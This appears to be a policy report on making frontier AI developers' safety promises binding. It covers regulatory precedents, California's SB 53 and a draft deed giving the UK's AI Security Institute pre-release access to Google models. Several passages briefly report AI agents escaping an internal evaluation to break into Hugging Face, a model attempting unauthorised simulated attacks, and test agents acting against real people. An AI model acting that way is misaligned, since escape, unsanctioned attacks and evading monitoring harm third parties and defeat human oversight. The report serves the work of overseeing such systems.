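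The CMA conceded that the main drawback of voluntary promises was a "lack of direct enforcement". It argued that the companies still had strong reasons to keep their promises, because it could demand information from them and impose conduct requirements if they broke them. It also thought the promises would bring results sooner and free its staff to work on other problems. In response to the consultation, Apple agreed to publish the share of reviews it completes within four days, and both companies agreed to tell the CMA more promptly if they found that someone had used app makers' data to compete with them.

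How good this arrangement is depends partly on how fast the CMA could replace it with a conduct requirement. The coalition estimated that imposing one and establishing a breach would take about a year, perhaps longer. The CMA expects a short process if it bases the requirement on the existing promises. The CMA's record in a related case gives the coalition's estimate some support. On 30 June 2026 the CMA began consulting on a requirement to let apps direct customers to other ways of paying. More than five months later, the CMA's official case page, *Apple's mobile platform*, listed no final decision. That dispute is more contentious, however, so the CMA might move faster on the app store promises.

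There is little evidence yet about whether Apple and Google are keeping their promises. They had to send their first reports by the end of September. The CMA promised to publish its initial findings before the end of the year, but had not done so by 5 December.

### How frontier AI compares

The housebuilders and SoftBank both ended up with binding promises, but for different reasons. The table compares the three cases with frontier AI on four conditions that might explain the results.

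| Condition | Housebuilders | SoftBank | Apple and Google | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite terms | Clear on which buildings, weaker on dates | Yes | Mostly no | Not yet |
| Few signatories | No, 53 | Yes, one | Yes, two | Yes, for the leading models |
| Something they need from the state | Approval to build | Political goodwill | Freedom from formal requirements | No approval needed to release a model |
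| Power over those who refuse | Ban on major development | None | Conduct requirements | None |

Definite terms would be the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. A promise to give AISI a model 28 days before release would be about as easy to check as Arm's headcount, provided both sides agreed in advance which models counted. The housebuilders' experience shows why the deadline matters as much as the promised action. Testing a model late is worth much less than repairing a building late, because the repair still makes the building safer for its residents, while the public already has the model.

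The number of signatories seems to matter less. The government used standard terms with dozens of housebuilders, and eventually declared those terms final. The scheme applied to every eligible property developer, which helped because a company that paid for repairs did not have to compete for new sites with one that had refused. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which makes negotiation easier, but any of them could lose customers by waiting 28 days while a rival launched immediately. Some of those rivals are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, and the UK would have trouble getting them to sign.

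AI developers also need much less from the state than housebuilders do. A housebuilder can't move a building site abroad and needs official approval for almost everything it builds, whereas an AI company needs neither a British site nor a British licence. Ministers may have other things to offer AI companies, but nothing as valuable to them as permission to build is to a housebuilder. SoftBank is a more encouraging example, because it made binding promises in return for goodwill. But it needed that goodwill for one purchase, at a politically awkward moment, and had to make its promises only once, whereas an AI developer would have to accept delays with each new model.

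The largest gap is that the government has no power over companies that refuse. Ministers could threaten AI developers with a new law, but the threat would be weaker than the one housebuilders faced in March 2023, because Parliament has not passed an equivalent of the Building Safety Act for AI. Even an available power doesn't make a promise binding if the regulator doesn't use it. In the app store case, the CMA chose not to use its power, partly to save time. AISI might make the same choice if it had to preserve a working relationship with the companies whose models it tests.

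Parliament could also copy the Takeover Code by letting developers choose whether to make a promise and giving an authority the power to enforce any they made. That would be a much smaller change than a licensing system, and companies might find it easier to accept. AISI could rely on the promises of developers that were willing to sign, but a developer that wanted to avoid testing could decline.

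## Which AI developers have given binding promises to regulators in other countries?

X, OpenAI and DeepSeek have all made binding promises about AI to authorities outside the UK. OpenAI's are the most closely related to the safety of frontier models, because they protect a committee that can stop the company from releasing one. None of the three companies promised to let a government test its models. Each authority already had a legal power it could use against the company, under data protection, charity or consumer law.

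California also binds developers by law, without negotiating with them. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### X and the posts that trained Grok

In 2024 the social network X used its European users' public posts to help train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU data protection regulator for companies whose main European base is in Ireland, thought this put users' rights at risk. On 8 August it applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the DPC ask the court to suspend, restrict or ban the use of personal data when the need is urgent.

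At the hearing, X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reported that X had claimed it might be unable to offer its service in Europe if the regulator won. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case.

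The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) did not announce an outside monitor, so the DPC presumably checks X's compliance itself. Because X gave its undertaking to a court, a breach could be contempt, which the court can punish with fines or by seizing assets.

The promise covered less than three months of posts, and the DPC's September announcement does not mention retraining any model already trained on them. It came from Twitter International Unlimited Company, X's Irish business, rather than from xAI, the company that develops Grok. It did not settle whether X had broken the law, and in April 2025 the DPC began a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

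X's promise is about privacy, so X could keep it and still release a dangerous model. But the case shows how quickly a regulator can act when it can go straight to a judge. The DPC got a binding halt to one kind of AI training on the day of the hearing.

### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and run from California. In 2024 it planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's control. That gave both states' attorneys general a say, because they supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

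Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. Under pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that Delaware would not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

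In return, OpenAI made promises about its Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

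California put OpenAI's promises in a memorandum of understanding, the name the UK uses for its non-binding deals with AI developers. But the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed has no clause making it non-binding. Each signatory confirmed that they had the authority to bind their side, a San Francisco court will settle disputes, and the document lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. It doesn't set a fine, so if OpenAI broke a promise, the Attorney General would probably have to ask the court for an order or use the state's powers over charities.

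The memorandum also gives Bonta's office ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new owner for the company or a new mission. The office can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review those changes.

These are the strongest promises any frontier developer has made in the three cases. OpenAI promised to preserve the committee's powers, but it didn't promise that the committee would use them. It also didn't promise to run any particular test or to show a model to either state. If OpenAI wants to change the committee's authority significantly, it has to tell Bonta beforehand, but the 21-day period doesn't apply.

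Critics also doubt that the nonprofit is independent enough to stand up to the company. OpenAI promised Delaware only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

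In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the agents escaped during an internal evaluation, so a power to stop releases would have come too late to prevent it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded better containment. But the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report such an incident to California.

### DeepSeek's warnings about false answers

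Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against two companies in the DeepSeek group, which makes a Chinese chatbot. It suspected that DeepSeek was not doing enough to warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek displayed a warning that its answers were "for reference only", but the warning was in English even for people who wrote in Italian.

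DeepSeek has no offices outside China, and the AGCM had trouble delivering its notice. The AGCM received no reply and published the notice in its official bulletin in June, according to AGCM's *PS12942* (2025). DeepSeek asked to see the case file in August, offered commitments in September and improved them twice. On 16 December the AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

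DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, and another warning on answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to translate its terms of use. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) described the result as the chatbot's first country-specific version.

The commitments have no end date. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and had to report to the AGCM within 120 days of receiving the decision. If DeepSeek breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches (AGCM, 2025). The AGCM can also reopen the case if the facts change or DeepSeek gave it misleading information.

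Besides the warnings, DeepSeek undertook to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, penalising false answers during training and giving the model access to current information. This is a rare binding promise about how a company builds its models. But it sets no target for the number of hallucinations and no test for measuring them, so the AGCM would struggle to prove a breach. DeepSeek also said it had already taken several of the measures. The AGCM welcomed the promise but thought the warnings were enough to settle the case.

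Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, declined to give an opinion on the case because it considered the matter its own responsibility under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed and went ahead. UK regulators could have similar disputes over general-purpose models, which don't fall entirely within one regulator's remit.

The AGCM has since accepted commitments from the French developer Mistral and from the company behind NOVA AI, a service that gives users access to several chatbots. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) covers all three cases and reports that the companies have added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows.

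### Where the authorities' bargaining power came from

| | X, Ireland | OpenAI, Delaware and California | DeepSeek, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal lever | Data protection law, with urgent access to a court | Charity law | Consumer law |
| Main promise | Stop training Grok on certain posts | Keep a safety committee that can halt releases | Warn users about false answers |
| Length | Permanent | California: until both sides agree to end it. Delaware: no end date announced | Unlimited |
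| Who checks | The DPC | The attorneys general | The AGCM |
| Penalty for a breach | Contempt of court | No set fine; California can go to court | €10,000 to €10 million, and possible suspension |
| Link to frontier safety | None | Close, but indirect | Weak |

All three authorities had their powers before the talks began. X faced a court order, OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring, and DeepSeek faced a possible finding that it had misled consumers. These cases suggest that UK authorities would need a power of their own before they could expect much from frontier developers.

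Each promise also stayed close to the purpose of the law used to obtain it. Ireland used privacy law and got a promise about personal data, while Italy used consumer law and got a promise about warnings. Charity law covered the release of models only because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make advanced AI benefit humanity. The UK couldn't use charity law this way with Google, which is an ordinary company.

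DeepSeek's case is more encouraging about jurisdiction. The company had no office in Europe and had already removed its app from Italian app stores, but it still negotiated with an Italian authority and accepted the authority's terms. However, translating a warning takes little effort, and DeepSeek might have refused if Italy had asked it to delay every new model by a month.

### How SB 53 makes developers keep their own promises

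California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, legally requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In the Seoul pledges, developers had already promised to publish such frameworks, but nobody could penalise them for ignoring what they had written.

These duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025). Each company's framework must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

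A developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will check every new model, before release, for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer then releases a model without that check, it has broken California law, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require the check. The state did not have to negotiate the promise, and it does not need the company's consent to enforce it.

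The state attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The penalty clause also covers failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and making certain false statements (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). Only the attorney general can sue under this clause (McGuireWoods, 2025).

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and made some types of incident reportable only if they cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check that developers were following their own safety protocols, according to another Assembly analysis. Without those audits, the attorney general has to rely more on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers, whom the law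 protects.

In autumn 2026, California adopted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### SB 53's first year

In an early dispute under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can word them ambiguously and later argue for the reading that suits it.

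The Hugging Face break-in was a bigger test of SB 53. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt (McGuireWoods). But the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

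In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have decided that it could accept a rule that also bound its rivals, which an undertaking from OpenAI alone would not do.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, sees SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and thinks California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure serious incidents are reported to the state.

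The main threat to the law comes from the federal government. President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their draft would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

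A Senate draft in September combined a similar override of state law with tougher federal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed something like this, state law would no longer require developers to follow their own frameworks, but they could face stricter control over releases.

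The federal government could also go to court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. By early December the federal government appears not to have brought or joined a similar lawsuit against SB 53, which was still in force.

### Negotiated promises or a general duty?

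Legislation can be as quick as negotiation. SB 53 took less than nine months from its introduction to Governor Newsom's signature, by the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). DeepSeek's commitments took about eight and a half months from the start of the case, and OpenAI's took more than a year. X's undertaking was far quicker, but it dealt with one urgent problem. California's process took more than a year and a half if it includes SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

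SB 53 has a clear advantage over undertakings when a company doesn't want to cooperate, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave gaps. A company with a very capable model and revenue of $400 million would not need a framework, and neither might one that found a way to train its models with less computing power.

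SB 53 can reward companies for promising less. A developer runs a greater risk of penalties if it commits to ten demanding tests than if it commits only to "appropriate" testing, because the vaguer promise is harder to break. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover but mostly lets the company set the standard. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change, though bad publicity may discourage this.

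An authority negotiating an undertaking can reject a weak offer. The CMA got better terms from Google that way, and DeepSeek improved its offer twice before the AGCM accepted it. The authority can also insist on approving any later changes. But it needs the company's agreement, so a developer in a strong bargaining position may be able to promise very little.

Neither approach has yet given a government the right to test a model before release. SB 53 doesn't require developers to submit models to the state or to AISI. If a developer promised in its framework to give AISI every new model 28 days before launch and then didn't, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. But AISI couldn't bring the case itself, and the developer could delete the promise. A British law modelled on SB 53 would need to require every framework to include access for AISI, leaving developers to write only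 the details.

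## What would a binding undertaking on model testing need to say?

A binding undertaking would need to specify which models AISI gets and when, what it can do with them, and how long the developer must then wait before launch. Given how often companies released models in 2026, a two-week wait that AISI could extend to four looks workable, but the 60-day minimum that Google accepted for its cookie plans is probably too long.

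Google DeepMind's promise is a good starting point because it is the firmest any developer has published. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company offers AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define those words or set a deadline.

### An illustrative draft

The terms below are illustrative. Neither Google nor the government has proposed them, and a lawyer would write them at greater length. They take the form of a deed with the Crown because no UK authority has a statutory power to accept an undertaking on this subject.

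1. Alphabet Inc., Google LLC and every other company in their group ("Google") give this undertaking to the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown.
2. A covered model is one that Google expects to beat every Google model AISI has already tested, on any test in the annex and by more than the margin set there. Any model that Google trains with more than 10^26 computing operations also counts. Products built on the same underlying model count as one model.
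3. Google notifies AISI within five working days of starting to use a covered model internally, and at least 28 days before releasing it.
4. Google gives AISI access to the model, both with and without its safeguards, and enough capacity to complete the tests in the annex. The model's weights stay on Google's servers.
5. Google does not release the model until AISI has had this access for 14 days, including at least five days with the final version. AISI can extend the 14 days to 28 by giving written reasons, or end the wait early. Time runs even if AISI is unable to test.
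6. If AISI reports a serious risk, Google replies in writing before release.
7. Release means giving the model to anyone outside Google, including selected partners, except for safety testing. Internal use is not release.
8. AISI limits access to named staff, monitors its tests as they run, and does not share the model or unpublished results without Google's consent. Google can ask AISI to leave trade secrets and dangerous details out of a report, but cannot change its conclusions.
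9. Google tells AISI within 72 hours if a covered model escapes a test environment, enters another organisation's systems without permission or evades monitoring. This applies during internal use, and even if nobody comes to harm.
10. An independent checker, whom AISI approves and Google pays, inspects Google's records and reports to AISI every three months.
11. The undertaking lasts three years. AISI and Google review the annex every six months. They publish any proposed change to the main terms, consult on it for 28 days and give reasons for the result.
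12. The Secretary of State can release Google early if it stops developing covered models. If Google starts again within the three years, its duties resume.
13. Google has a reasonable excuse if an event outside its control stopped it from complying and it told AISI within 24 hours. Competition from rivals and a shortage of staff are not excuses.

The draft leaves open what Google would pay for a breach and what would happen if the US government asked the company to withhold a model.

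### Which models should count?

A test based on computing power is easier to apply. Google knows how many operations it used to train a model, and California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so over time a more dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

A test based on capability is closer to what AISI cares about, but a fixed score goes out of date in the opposite way, because a score that only the best model reaches today may be ordinary in a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would rise more than twentyfold over the three years the draft covers.

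Open-weight models add to the problem. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Under a fixed threshold, Google might soon have to wait before selling a model no more capable than one anybody could download.

The draft compares each new model with the earlier Google models that AISI has tested, so the standard rises as the models improve. If it compared new models with everything Google had released, Google could avoid testing by releasing a series of slightly better models. The computing threshold is a crude backup in case Google underestimates a model's capabilities.

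This definition has two weaknesses. Google would have to predict a model's scores before AISI has seen it, and AISI would have to test some models that beat Google's previous model but are well behind a rival's. The second seems tolerable, since AISI can end the wait early for a model that doesn't interest it.

The draft treats products built on the same model as a single model because developers sometimes sell a model under several names. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, for example, differ only in their safeguards. A developer shouldn't have to wait twice for the same model, or be able to avoid a test by renaming it.

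### Who makes the promise, and to whom?

The memorandum names only Google LLC, whereas the cookie commitments bound the whole corporate group. The CMA accepted a definition of the group based on the Enterprise Act 2002, and an AI undertaking could use the same one.

A minister would have to receive the promise on AISI's behalf. AISI's researchers may also find it easier to work with Google's if somebody else decides whether to sue. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

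### What notice and access does AISI need?

AISI has sometimes had little time to prepare. It received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that Anthropic called this "fairly short notice". That compilation of public statements was produced partly by an AI model, with human spot checks, so its details need some caution. It also reports that METR received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it, so longer notice is possible.

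The undertaking has to give testers access to a version of the model without safeguards, because if they can't turn off the model's filters, their tests will mostly measure how well the filters work.

OpenAI has evidently already accepted testing of its models without cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of the model with its cyber filters off. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors, though only against simulated targets. The results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also come from models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

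Evaluators often receive an early version that differs from the public release, so the draft reserves five days for testing the final version. Otherwise, Google could hand over an unfinished model, improve it for a fortnight and release a version AISI had never tested.

AISI can run most of these tests by sending requests to a model on Google's servers. It doesn't need its own copy of the weights, which would be another target for thieves. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) ran workshops on secure access for outside evaluators and produced a matrix of the risks of different types of access. Google and AISI could use something similar to decide when a test justifies deeper access.

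### Does internal use count as release?

Developers use their best models before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and warns that rules about releases may not cover the risks during this period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is probably necessary but not sufficient, and calls for evaluations earlier in development. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, supports METR's argument.

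Under the draft, Google would have to notify AISI when it used a model internally, so that AISI knew the model existed, and would have to report any escape. Banning internal use until AISI had finished testing would be impractical, because Google has to use a model to find its faults and build its safeguards.

Early access would also help Google. If it gave AISI a stable version as soon as internal use began, the waiting period would overlap with Google's own testing. If internal use lasted six weeks, as it did for Mythos Preview, even a 28-day wait would not delay the launch.

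Release to selected partners is different, because people outside the company can use the model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, so a definition limited to public releases would not have covered the model that started the argument.

### How long should the wait be?

Two of Anthropic's launches show why 60 days is difficult. The company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If Anthropic had given a similar undertaking covering both models, it would have had to give AISI access by the dates below to keep those launch dates.

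| Length of wait | Access to Mythos 5.1 by | Access to Opus 5.5 by | Time AISI would have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3 July | 24 July | 39 days |
| 28 days | 4 August | 25 August | 7 days |
| 14 days | 18 August | 8 September | None |

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5. If OpenAI had accepted the same terms, a 60-day wait would have left AISI with four models to test at once for more than five weeks. Even a 14-day wait would have left it with three at once for two weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard AISI's technical staff as its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

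If Anthropic had finished each model just before its actual launch, a 60-day wait would have moved Mythos 5.1 to 31 October and Opus 5.5 to 21 November. The models would still have come out three weeks apart, but each would have reached customers two months later, while rivals that had not signed the undertaking could have launched immediately.

A 60-day wait would be long in this market. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay in training the company's next model "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 60-day wait would be 18 days longer and would apply to every covered model. Amodei adds that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares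 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The problem extends beyond one busy month. According to the launch dates in miclchen's compilation, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. A 60-day wait could have taken up nearly all the time between two models.

The 14-day figure comes from Anthropic's practice. Lotz explains that the company will wait that long after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic calls the policy experimental, and its purpose is to slow down AI that improves AI, not to give a government time for tests. Still, it suggests that at least one leading developer can accept a two-week wait.

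Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Reuters reported that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic may be willing to accept the longer wait because a law would also bind its American rivals.

It is harder to say whether 14 days is enough for AISI. The draft would give it more time than it had for any of the three models for which miclchen gives figures (less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, 8 days for Opus 4.5 and 3 working days for Opus 4.6). But those figures mainly reflect how much time Anthropic allowed, and a good test may need longer. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments.

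Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. That is four weeks, so the draft lets AISI extend the wait to 28 days. AISI might extend the wait whenever it is allowed to, but Google could avoid any delay by giving AISI access four weeks before launch.

Anthropic could probably have met the shorter limit for Mythos 5.1 without moving the launch, since METR had access to that model for 10 business days beforehand.

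### What happens when the wait ends?

The draft gives the AI Security Institute time to test a model but no power to block its release. The institute has said that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. If a release depended on its approval, it would have to start issuing something very like a certificate.

Google could therefore read a worrying report, reply to it and launch anyway, which is the draft's biggest concession. A veto would be safer, but someone would first have to define an unacceptable risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that decision must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, so it would be odd to settle it in a deed with one company. Even without a veto, the report would make it hard for Google to claim later that it had not been warned.

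Google also shouldn't have to wait for AISI to solve its own problems. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people that was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around the end of September. If Anthropic had submitted Mythos 5.1 in August, AISI might have been unable to run the most important tests, but the 14 days allowed under the draft would still have run out.

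### Security, incidents and the checker

AISI's accident is also a reason for the institute to accept duties of its own. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time. Google could reasonably ask AISI to commit to both in writing before handing over a model with no safeguards.

Confidentiality is harder to get right. AISI can't publish everything it finds, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. But if Google could edit the conclusions, the public would learn little from a published report. The draft lets Google object to particular details but leaves AISI to decide what to publish.

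California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident clause includes events that harm nobody. Google's lawyers should be familiar with the 72-hour deadline, since UK data protection law already sets the same one for reporting many personal data breaches.

Someone also has to check for things AISI wouldn't know about. AISI would know about the models Google submitted, but not about one that Google had wrongly treated as exempt. A checker could compare Google's internal test scores with the annex, confirm that the released version was the one tested, and look for unreported incidents.

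An AI undertaking would need technical people to monitor it from the start, whereas the bank that monitored Google's cookie promises only later needed technical help. These people could come from the embedded evaluators that some developers have agreed to host. Such evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

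GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators assess companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. These evaluators judge how risky a company's practices are, whereas the checker would only assess whether Google had done what it promised. The same team could do both jobs, which would limit the number of outsiders with access to secrets. Google would pay the checker, so it should not be able to dismiss the checker without AISI's consent.

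### How long should it last, and what excuses a breach?

The draft keeps the memorandum's term of 36 months. Google's cookie commitments had a six-year term, but it is hard to predict what a frontier model will look like in 2032. A fixed term would still leave AISI better off than it is now. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Narayan in October whether the institute's restored access would last, the minister replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

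The clause on early release deals with a weakness in the cookie case, where the CMA could not revive the commitments if Google changed its mind. The parties to a deed can agree that the duties will resume if the developer changes its mind.

"Reasonable excuse" comes from section 31E of the Competition Act, which doesn't list what counts. Giving examples in the undertaking would help avoid disputes. Google would have an excuse if thieves stole a model and put it online, provided it told AISI promptly. It would not have one if it brought a launch forward because a rival had launched first. An honest mistake about whether a model was covered is harder to judge. A court would probably ask whether Google had run the tests in the annex before deciding that the model wasn't covered, which is another reason to keep the checker.

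### Is the flexibility worth having?

Parliament could put most of these terms in an Act, but AISI and Google could tailor an undertaking to the company and change it without waiting for Parliament.

This is valuable because AI is changing quickly. AISI used to put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and now puts them 4 to 7 months behind. If a test in the annex became too easy, AISI and Google could replace it at the next six-monthly review. Ministers could make changes almost as quickly under an Act that let them set the details by regulations, so the advantage is largest over an Act that fixes the details itself.

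Fitting the terms to each company is also useful. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model after release, so it might have to wait the full 28 days every time. One that sells access only through its own servers can switch a model off, so it could reasonably get the shorter wait.

An obvious danger is that rivals end up with unequal terms. If Google had to wait 14 days and OpenAI only seven, Google would be at a disadvantage because it had signed first or bargained badly. A common template would prevent most of this. Every company would accept the same definition, notice and wait, and the annex would list any differences and the reasons for them. A clause that gave each company the best terms any rival had obtained would let one weak deal weaken all the others, though it would look fairer. A template also would not help with a developer that refused to sign anything.

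A more fundamental objection is that the undertaking would be negotiated privately, without the people at risk from the model. AISI's existing agreements with developers are mostly unpublished, which adds to this concern. The government could publish a draft and consult on it, as the CMA did twice with Google's cookie commitments, which became stronger as a result. Some of the annex would have to remain secret, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. That reason for secrecy does not apply to the definition, the length of the wait or the excuses.

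AISI would also depend on Google for much of its information. Google would estimate a model's capabilities, count the computing operations and decide when internal use had begun. The checker would help, and so would a statement signed by a senior executive, which Google already had to provide in the cookie case. But in that case the CMA could also demand documents under statutory powers, which AISI lacks. A deed can partly make up for this by requiring Google to open its records, but if Google refused, the government would have to go to court for an order.

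The most serious risk is probably that AISI gives way over time. It needs Google's cooperation on the next model, so it will be tempted to agree when the company asks for a shorter wait on the current one. The two most recent figures for Anthropic's models, 8 days and then 3 working days, show that testing time can shrink when its length isn't fixed, though they don't prove that AISI gave way.

The draft's main protection is that the old terms continue until both sides agree to new ones, so Google would have to publicly persuade AISI to change them. The 28-day consultation would let safety researchers and rival developers object. The government could also promise to tell Parliament before accepting a shorter wait.

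These protections would be weakest when the three years ran out, because Google would then be free to leave and AISI would have to negotiate a new undertaking from the beginning.

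## Do undertakings deter companies as well as penalties do?

An undertaking deters a company about as well as a fine does if breaking it leads to a fine of similar size. If a court can only order the company to do what it promised, the first breach costs the company very little. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide turnover for breaking new competition commitments. No UK authority can impose such a fine on a developer for breaking a promise to AISI.

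The evidence on deterrence is weaker than the theory. Regulators publish how many undertakings they accept and the value of the fines they impose, but nobody can count the breaches that companies considered and decided against.

### Why the first breach can be almost free

Economists usually start from a simple model that Gary Becker set out in 1968. In this model, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule.

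The table applies three sets of rules to a hypothetical developer with a turnover of £10 billion a year. The developer could make an extra £40 million by launching a model four weeks early without AISI's test, and there is a 50% chance that the authorities would find out and act. All the figures are invented.

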